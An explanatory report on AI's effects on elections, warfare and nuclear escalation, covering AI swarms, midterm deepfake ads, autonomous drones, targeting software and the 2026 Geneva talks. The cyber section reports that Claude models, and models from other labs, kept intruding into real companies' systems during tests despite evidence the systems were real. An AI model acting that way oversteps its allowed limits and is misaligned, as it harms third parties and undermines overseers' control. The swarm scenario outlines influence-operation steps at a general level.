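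A chatbot can also affect an election by getting facts wrong. If it gives voters the wrong date, they may miss the vote even though their views haven't changed. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found chatbots' answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, to be about 92% to 95% accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

Political groups, as well as companies, are trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a new industry that advises candidates on how to do so. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and suggests how to change it. A right-leaning centre published research on which sources the models cite most.

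### Fake people and fake agreement

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, so outsiders can influence a society without controlling its chatbots. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could fake this agreement. These agents would keep their identities and memories over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

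Suppose a foreign government wants people in one region to believe that their electoral commission is corrupt. A swarm might go about it like this:

1. The agents map the region's online communities and find out what each one cares about.
2. They join as plausible locals, such as a nurse or a football fan, and spend months chatting about ordinary things.
3. A few of them raise doubts about the commission, each in different words, and others like the posts or add stories of their own.
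4. The platform's algorithm sees a lively discussion and shows it to more people.
5. The agents compare which versions got the best response and spread those.
6. Real members notice that people with very different politics seem to agree, and some start repeating the claim themselves.

Networks of fake accounts deceive people by appearing to be many independent sources. Reports from fifty people who each saw a ballot box go missing are strong evidence that something went wrong, but the same reports from fifty accounts run by one operator are a single claim with nothing to support it. Older networks were often easy to spot because their accounts posted nearly the same thing at the same time. Language models can vary the wording, slang and timing so that the accounts look unconnected.

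A swarm could also bombard a journalist or politician with abuse until they withdrew from public life. Or it could publish material meant for other AI systems to read. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" already copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that it mainly targets the software that collects training data for language models. If this works, outsiders could change a company's chatbot without the company's knowledge.

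Such swarms may not exist yet. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October paper with some of the same authors, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a population while hiding who is behind it. The researchers expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply the strategy and local knowledge while AI translates, varies the messages and maintains the false identities.

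In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. The operatives placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). In another, state-backed campaign, the operators published more articles after they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Around the 2024 American election, intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign operations that were already experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

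These cases show that AI helps propagandists write more and get their work published, but not that readers changed their minds. The sample is also incomplete, because OpenAI can report only on people who use its products and get caught. An operation that ran an open model on its own computers wouldn't appear in any laboratory's report, so the lack of confirmed swarms is weaker evidence that none exist than it might seem.

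### When people stop believing real evidence

Fakes can do harm even if they fool nobody. Suppose ten genuine videos of politicians taking bribes appear in a year, along with one fake. Someone who believes every video will be right about ten of the eleven. If AI raises the number of fakes to ninety, that person will be right only one time in ten. It then becomes reasonable to ignore all such videos, and the ten politicians who took bribes can say that theirs are fake.

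Politicians have already used this excuse. During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters were AI-generated, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported. Exposing a fake doesn't necessarily help, because it reminds people that other evidence might be fake. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may even want people to discover their work for this reason.

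Travis Ridout, a political scientist who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, worries that voters will stop believing anything and so find it hard to vote on the basis of facts. It isn't clear how far this has gone. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March 2026 Marist survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. But expecting misinformation is different from rejecting true information, and some extra suspicion is healthy. People might respond by relying more on news outlets that check their material, which would be better than believing whatever appears in a feed.

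### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites the journalism institute Poynter for these figures.

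By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 video ads made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose it, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). This count is certainly too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers look for disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for signs of AI themselves, so they miss ads in which AI is hard to spot. Ads with clear disclaimers are easier to find this way, so the true share without disclosure may be higher.

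The totals include very different uses of AI. Some campaigns only generated stock footage, such as a handshake, while others faked their opponents. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that in another ad, viewed millions of times, a fake Talarico in a dress sang about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things".

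These figures show what campaigns thought was worth buying and how many times a video played, but they don't measure any effect on votes. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all advertising for the election cycle at over $7 billion, so the AI share would be under 3% if the two counts cover the same races.

Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reached its conclusion after heavy Republican losses. But the election result can't show how people would have voted without the ads. The ads may have reduced Talarico's margin, or they may have annoyed people and helped him. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads, ideally by choosing at random who saw them. Such experiments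 with ordinary campaign ads have found only small effects on how much people like a candidate, and there is no obvious reason the same message would work much better with AI-made pictures.

### Is attention the real limit?

Sceptics argue that making lies easier to produce won't make many more people believe them. They say that lies have never been scarce, that people have limited time and many avoid politics when they can, and that those who seek out political falsehoods often believe them already. Many of the viral fakes that PolitiFact examined in 2024 were real recordings edited misleadingly without AI, so their makers apparently didn't need it.

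The best evidence for this view comes from operations and experiments that failed to influence many people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to interfere in American politics in 2016, just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Ten years later, the UBI experiment used far better technology, but 40% of the treated group still never encountered the message.

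Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation relied on people, who are expensive and slow, and that AI removes those limits. This answer is weak by itself, because people wouldn't have any more time to read a thousand times as many posts. The better argument is that a swarm's agents would join groups that people already read, so they wouldn't have to attract an audience, and would look like fellow members instead of political advertisers.

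Some harms also don't require a large audience. A campaign of abuse against a dozen election officials succeeds if they resign. False stories can also reach the public through a few influential readers. Only about 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials and teachers whose views others hear on the radio or in conversation. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that signs of a fake can disappear as a story is passed on, since someone who hears a rumour on the radio can't inspect the account that started it.

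For now, the sceptics have the stronger case on mass persuasion, because they have measured results while their opponents mostly have projections. Their evidence is much less relevant to harassment, or to fake agreement inside small communities, which neither the Twitter study nor the UBI experiment tested. News habits could also change. In August 2025, only 9% of Americans got news from chatbots often or sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. If that share rose to 50%, a lack of attention would protect people much less.

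### Labels and other defences

Labels are the most common legal response. FiftyPlusOne reports that at least 29 American states have laws on AI in campaign ads, but that most only require a label on ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and that many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. There is no federal rule. Labels are also easy to hide. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a realistic deepfake ad with "AI-generated" in small type in the bottom corner.

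Even a prominent label solves only part of the problem. Few people would have thought the video of Talarico singing was real, but viewers might still have believed what the song implied about his policies. Ridout thinks false claims in an ad can influence even voters who know the ad is AI-generated. If only some fakes carry labels, people may also assume anything without a label is real.

The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed writes that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is genuine may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

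Teaching people about AI persuasion shows some promise. Orchinik and Rand, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against it. Conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories could also help, but like propaganda, they only work on people they reach, and a committed conspiracy theorist may not volunteer for one.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to counter swarms by looking for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. Users could then choose to hide posts that probably came from a swarm. This avoids making anyone the official judge of truth, but real protesters also post about the same thing at the same time, so a poorly designed system would silence them. Swarms could also learn to imitate real protests. The researchers accept that no detector will catch everything, and aim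 to make attacks more expensive. They expect resistance from politicians who benefit from misleading content and from platforms that profit from the extra activity.

A company that steers its own chatbot should be easier to catch, because the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly send the same questions and look for changes in the answers. The chatbot in their experiment argued against UBI with its supporters and for it with its opponents, so an auditor with only one account would have seen only one of the two arguments. An auditor who asked many questions about jobs and money, from many accounts that expressed different views, would have had a good chance of discovering both.

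## What does AI change in the way wars are fought?

Armies now use AI to guide weapons, break into computers and choose what to attack. The software does work that trained people used to do, so the same number of people can carry out many more attacks. How much those people still decide varies widely, and official descriptions of a weapon or procedure are often unreliable on this point.

### Weapons that find their own targets

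An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some date from the Second World War, when navies fired torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. Dozens of countries have long protected their warships with guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 weapon systems in service that could attack targets without an operator. Older autonomous weapons detect something that stands out, such as a ship's noise or a radar signal. AI lets a weapon recognise a truck or a person through a cheap camera.

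In Ukraine, radio jamming is a main reason for putting AI on drones. An operator flies a small attack drone through a video link, and jamming tends to break the link near the target, when aiming matters most. The simplest remedy is to let the drone finish the attack. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it. A person has chosen the target, so this isn't an autonomous weapon. A more advanced drone flies to an area without using satellite navigation, compares what its camera sees with images of military vehicles, and attacks the best match. Its operator has chosen the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, but not the particular vehicle.

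Machine guidance reduces the number of drones and skilled pilots needed to hit a target. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that machine guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures may be biased, because the people best placed to supply them are soldiers who want such drones and companies that sell them.

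It is hard to say how often drones already choose their own targets. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya by itself. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that both Russia and Ukraine used AI to recognise targets and steer towards them, but that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. That same month, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported that AI could correct a drone's course under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator.

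On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a small computer that costs about $100. This doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Investigators can learn from a wreck what its software could do, but not always which functions were switched on. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin believes that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their optical guidance, and that it used residents' videos to check the damage.

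Drones don't need full autonomy to kill large numbers of civilians. In Sudan, they caused 80% of civilian deaths this year, according to United Nations figures cited by NPR. *Killer robots* (NPR, 2026) adds that people remain remotely in control for now. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave much of today's drone warfare as it is. AI also makes remote killing easier when a person chooses the target. In 2020, assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remotely controlled machine gun. Its operator was more than 1,000 miles away, and Maas and colleagues say AI reportedly corrected for a control delay of over 1.5 seconds.

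### Could cheap drones become weapons of mass destruction?

If a weapon needs no operator, its owner can kill more people just by buying more weapons, without finding a person to fire each one. For this reason, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* describes some types of autonomous weapons as scalable weapons of mass destruction. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* adds that as these weapons spread, someone who wants to use them for mass killing is more likely to get large numbers of them.

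Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* uses a deliberately crude model with no defences, ten billion people and one self-destructing drone for each of them. A small drone with a camera cost $30 in 2018, so the total would be $300 billion. Turchin assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on a single weapon, or $10 per drone. He thinks mass production could bring the cost that low, because he estimates that making a thousand times as many drones cuts the unit cost by a factor of seven, to about $1.30.

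Turchin's scenario for extinction by drones depends on more than a low price. The drones would also need to reach targets more than 1,000 km away, perhaps aboard larger carriers, whereas the $30 model flies for ten minutes. A billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes. They would have to get past nets, guns, lasers, jamming and other drones. Some state would need a reason, such as an arms race or a world war, to build a vast fleet for use against civilians. Superintelligence would also have to arrive late enough for drones to matter. Turchin puts the chance of extinction by this route at roughly 1%, though he doesn't derive the figure from his model.

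Turchin and Denkenberger therefore worry more about instability, because a drone war could escalate gradually and attackers could stay anonymous. Turchin adds that a drone fleet might threaten a rival's nuclear forces. Both expect air defences to limit the risk, but they also imagine drones that avoid those defences by crawling or by hopping between places where they can recharge in the sun.

Maas and colleagues use a lower threshold for a global catastrophe, at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years, and still doubt that drone swarms will reach it soon. They examine an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who assumes that a drone costs $100, that delivery doubles the price and that half the drones succeed. Causing 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million, compared with about $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with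 three nuclear warheads. Cost alone would therefore not rule out a swarm, and building one would not require uranium or plutonium.

Maas and colleagues' argument about production has held up poorly. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 alone. The forecast covered military drones with established supply chains rather than modified hobby drones, but the war in Ukraine has shown that a country under attack can build small drones by the million. Maas and colleagues did foresee that a war between well-matched states might change production this much.

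*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) reports that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. At that failure rate, Turchin's highest affordable price per drone would fall from $10 to between $2 and $4. Machine guidance could raise it to $7 or $8, but the guidance computer in the Russian drones alone costs about $100.

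Long-range drones also face stronger defences. By September 2026, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Ukraine now uses interceptor drones against them, and in November it brought one down with a laser for the first time. Russia apparently intends to overwhelm these defences with numbers. Zoria reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. President Zelenskyy attributed the plans to internal Russian documents.

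Actual deaths per drone are far below one. Ukraine's air force counted more than 50,000 long-range Russian drones in 2025, and United Nations monitors recorded about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine that year from all weapons. Even if these drones had caused all of those deaths, that would be about one death for every twenty drones. Many of the drones were decoys or aimed at power stations, so a fleet designed to target people would kill more. But once a city had a few hours to respond, the fleet would probably not come close to Aguirre's figure of one casualty for every two drones.

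A drone swarm could most plausibly kill on a mass scale in a surprise attack on an unprotected city. In June 2025, Ukraine hid more than a hundred drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and destroyed bombers on the ground, which shows that an attacker can overcome drones' limited range on a small scale. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher whom Maas and colleagues quote, thinks a swarm could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A swarm that did so could fairly be called a weapon of mass destruction. But a global catastrophe would require attacks to succeed in many cities, even after the first attack had warned the others. The evidence from Ukraine supports Turchin and Denkenberger's doubts about such a catastrophe.

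### Breaking into computers

AI can do work in cyber operations that used to depend on a small number of experts. People choose the target and the aim, such as stealing plans or shutting down a railway. AI can then search the target's software for flaws, work out how to use one, and look for a way further into the network. Copying software costs almost nothing, whereas someone has to build every drone and carry it within range. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested in 2018 that narrow AI might become superhuman at finding software flaws long before it had general intelligence.

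Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that public records for 2026 listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share of known flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number they use has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 this year.

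Defenders benefit from the same searches, provided they can repair what they find. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. Others are much slower. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. In the short run, these searches probably help attackers, especially against hospitals and power companies that can't easily stop their machines to install an update. Over a longer period, they could help defenders, who can search their own code before they release it and gradually reduce the number of old flaws.

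AI models have also broken into real companies during tests. OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face, and Anthropic described four cases involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models carried on despite evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their own models.

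These incidents show that AI can get into ordinary businesses without an expert directing each step, but not that it could get into a well-defended military network. The accidental targets may matter more to an army. If a commander sends AI agents to disable an enemy's fuel supplier and they stray into a hospital's computers, the commander may not find out until the hospital stops working.

### Software that proposes targets

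A decision-support system that an army uses to choose targets might combine phone records, drone footage and lists of known fighters, give each person or building a score, and recommend those above a threshold to an officer. If officers lower the threshold, they get more targets and more mistakes.

The most detailed published figures on AI in warfare concern Israel's war in Gaza. Most come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *'Lavender'*, an investigation that +972 Magazine published in April 2024. It is named after a system that marked people as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

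| Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| 100 targets a day in Gaza with AI, compared with 50 a year before | Aviv Kochavi, former head of the Israeli military |
| Up to 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | The anonymous officers |
| About 20 seconds to review a target | The anonymous officers |
| About 10% of people marked by mistake | The anonymous officers, citing an army check of several hundred cases |
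| 15 to 20 civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a junior militant | The anonymous officers |

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that its systems were merely tools for analysts, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers described the first weeks of the war. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the software or the records.

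If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of office work, and about 3,700 of them would have been on the list by mistake. That figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list, and because it excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025, but no public count shows how many died in strikes that software had recommended.

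### Does a person's approval amount to control?

Armies often answer criticism of such systems by saying that a human approves every strike. Whether this is real control depends on what that person can find out in the time available. The officers told Abraham that they spent the 20 seconds mainly on confirming that the target was a man. This check would reveal a mistake if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male rescue worker whose phone records resembled a fighter's. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues described, people were less likely to correct an AI when doing so took extra effort. Officers working through a long list of targets during a war may be even less likely to do so.

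A reviewer with two hours, the original intelligence and permission to say no has real control, but one with only 20 seconds and a score can do little except agree. The label "autonomous weapon" can be misleading about how much human judgement was involved. An officer who spends a day studying an isolated radar station, then launches an autonomous missile at it, has exercised more judgement than one who approves a hundred recommended names in a morning, although only the missile counts as an autonomous weapon.

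Defenders of military AI argue that machines could be more careful than soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway, but a robot could wait because it has no life to protect. Designers can also build in limits. Turchin mentions drones that switch off after ten hours or cannot leave a defined area. Bondar's figures suggest that AI already helps weapons hit what they are aimed at. But an accurate weapon still kills civilians if it is aimed at the wrong target, and there is much less public evidence that AI is better than people at telling a fighter from a civilian, especially when the enemy is trying to fool it.

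AI targeting software could also make more mistakes in total than human analysts despite a lower error rate, because it finds many more targets. Suppose analysts find 50 targets a year and get 10% wrong, which is five mistakes. Software that finds 100 a day and gets 2% wrong would make 730 mistakes a year. An army that made no more strikes than before would harm fewer innocent people with the software, but armies buy these systems partly to strike more often.

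Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. People who care only about the number of deaths will disagree if machines ever prove safer. Requiring human approval is also a military disadvantage, because jamming can cut a weapon off from the person who must approve its use. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance its survival against such ethical concerns.

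Hinds also says that the commander remains legally responsible, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. Responsibility is clear enough when one officer launches one weapon, but it is harder to assign with a list of 37,000 names. The reviewer followed the procedure, the programmer never chose a target, and the commander may not have seen the name. It makes the most sense to hold responsible the people who set the threshold and the review time, because those choices largely determine how many mistakes get through.

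### What the Geneva conference agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Before the convention's review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year, with the support of the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo.

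Most governments, around 100, backed legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, including some that were only open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

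Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and resisted formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to a Politico report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

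Russia's main legal argument, according to the legal news service Jurist, was that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. This is partly right, since the law forbids attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. But most of the governments taking part replied that the law was not designed for automated targeting. It doesn't specify, for example, how long a drone may search for targets by itself or how long a reviewer must spend checking a name.

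Supporters of a treaty gave way step by step on the final night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in wording. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
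| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The decision doesn't prohibit any weapon, and its final phrase commits governments to very little. "Elaborate" means experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, but Russia had refused to call this negotiation. "By consensus" means any member can block the text. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and the experts will recommend which when they report in 2028. The member states would then have to agree again, so an opponent can block both the draft and any move to make it binding.

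The conference's Swiss president called the outcome of the talks a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier.

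Even a binding treaty would be hard to check. South Korea once placed sentry guns with an optional autonomous mode on its border with the North, and an inspector can't tell from the outside which mode a gun will use in a war. Governments have restricted weapons before, as when the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers in 1995. But no army depended on those lasers yet, whereas some armies already depend on drones with machine guidance.

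Countries willing to restrict AI weapons could write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

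## Could AI start or escalate a war that nobody wanted?

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, argues that the most serious dangers of AI in nuclear affairs may come from software that never controls a weapon but shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). Public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that decides by itself to launch a missile, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Governments find that idea fairly easy to reject.

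A war that nobody wanted is one that neither government would have chosen if it had known the facts or had longer to think. This excludes a war that a government starts because it fears a rival's growing lead in AI. AI could help cause an unwanted war through a false warning, forged evidence, reactions too fast for people to interrupt, or advice that favours force.

### A false warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the alerts. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command to the Soviet leader, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov reported a malfunction instead. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the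 satellite system because it was new. Ground radar never confirmed the missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the glare of rocket engines. Nobody knows whether war would have followed if Petrov had passed on the warning, since his superiors might have doubted it too.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that the United States is now modernising its nuclear command and communications. Suppose a warning centre uses AI to interpret its satellite data, and an unusual reflection produces a heat pattern that is new to the software, which labels it a missile. The software learned to recognise a nuclear attack from tests and simulations because there are no recordings of a real one. The duty officer passes the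 warning on, and a leader with ten minutes left launches before the supposed missile can land. The officer could prevent this by waiting for radar to confirm the warning, or the leader could wait for an explosion, which is easier for a country whose submarines could still retaliate afterwards.

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose an attack is under way in one check per million, and the system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm once per 100,000 checks. Over 100 million checks, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

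This example probably exaggerates how often an alarm would be real. At one check a minute, it implies a nuclear attack about every two years. The result also depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| The original example | 9% |
| The system gives a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| A crisis makes an attack 100 times as likely | 91% |
| A second, independent system with the same accuracy also gives an alarm | 99.99% |

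Adding a second sensor helps far more than improving the first, but only if the two don't make the same mistakes. Radar was useful in 1983 because sunlight on clouds doesn't affect it. If one AI model interpreted both the satellite and radar data, a single flaw in the model could produce both alarms, and the officer would see what looked like independent confirmation.

A false alarm is most dangerous when relations are already bad (the crisis row), because commanders would then be right to take it more seriously and would be less inclined to wait. Reliability also has a drawback. Petrov had reason to doubt his satellites because he knew they were new, but an officer who has watched a system work perfectly for ten years has little reason to doubt it and could easily mistake a 99% detection rate for 99% certainty that an alarm is real.

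### Forged evidence in a crisis

False information can also come from an enemy, a third country or a prankster. Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours have troops along their border, and a video appears in which a general from one side orders an attack on a city. It spreads for several hours before anyone can show it is fake. Crowds and members of parliament demand action, so the threatened government moves its missiles out of their bases. The neighbour sees this by satellite, and its army prepares to strike the missiles first. By then, proving the video fake may not end the crisis, because the missile movements are real.

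The best time to stop this is before the missiles move. A minister could call the other government, and intelligence officers could check whether the general's troops are doing anything that fits the order. In March 2022, hackers spread a fake video of President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Zelenskyy quickly posted a denial, and the soldiers kept fighting. The fake was crude, and Ukrainians had been expecting something like it.

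A government may have less time in other crises. Perry World House notes that a conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. During the fighting, a fake video circulated of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting to aircraft losses. There is no public evidence that it affected either government's decisions. Governments have their own intelligence and are harder to fool than the public, so the more plausible danger is that a fake makes it politically difficult for them to wait.

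Fakes can also make people distrust a genuine message. If a president calls to say that a launch was an accident, the person at the other end has to be sure the voice is real. A secure line with an agreed way to confirm who is speaking would solve most of this problem, but both governments have to set it up before a crisis. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

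### Reactions too fast to interrupt

In one hypothetical case, two navies with automatic defences are operating in a disputed strait. A patrol drone from one navy strays towards the other's ship, which shoots it down. Software on the drone's mother ship classifies this as the start of an attack and fires at the other ship's radar. The damaged ship automatically fires missiles back at the launcher. All of this takes less than a minute, and every system follows its instructions. By the time the admirals find out, sailors on both sides are dead and each government believes the other fired first.

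People would have to prevent most of this in advance. They could let a ship shoot down an incoming missile automatically but require an officer's approval before it fires at the attacker. The ship would still be protected, but the exchange could not continue automatically after the first shot. If an exchange did happen, the two governments could still treat it as an accident afterward, though public anger would make that harder.

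Financial markets have had a similar problem. During the flash crash of 2010, an American futures exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchange could do this because it controlled the market, whereas no one has the authority to order two opposing navies to pause.

There is no known case of automated weapons starting a war, and warships have carried automated defences for decades. Serious mistakes have happened, though. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had very little time to question the identification. Britain was an ally and didn't retaliate, but a rival in a crisis might have.

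AI agents that attack computers could cause a similar escalation. Suppose a state sends agents into an enemy's supply network and they stray into computers that also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy might conclude that the agents were sent to disable its missiles before a first strike. The attacking state could reduce this danger by forbidding its agents to enter certain networks, but incidents in 2026, when AI models broke into real companies during tests, show that such limits can fail.

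### Advice that favours force

AI advice can be dangerous even when the system works as intended. For example, an official might ask a language model how to respond to a rival's troop movements. The model recommends a nuclear threat, the official includes it in a list of options, and the president chooses it. The rival then makes its own threat instead of backing down. The official could have left the option out, and the president could have rejected it, so the escalation depends on people accepting the model's advice.

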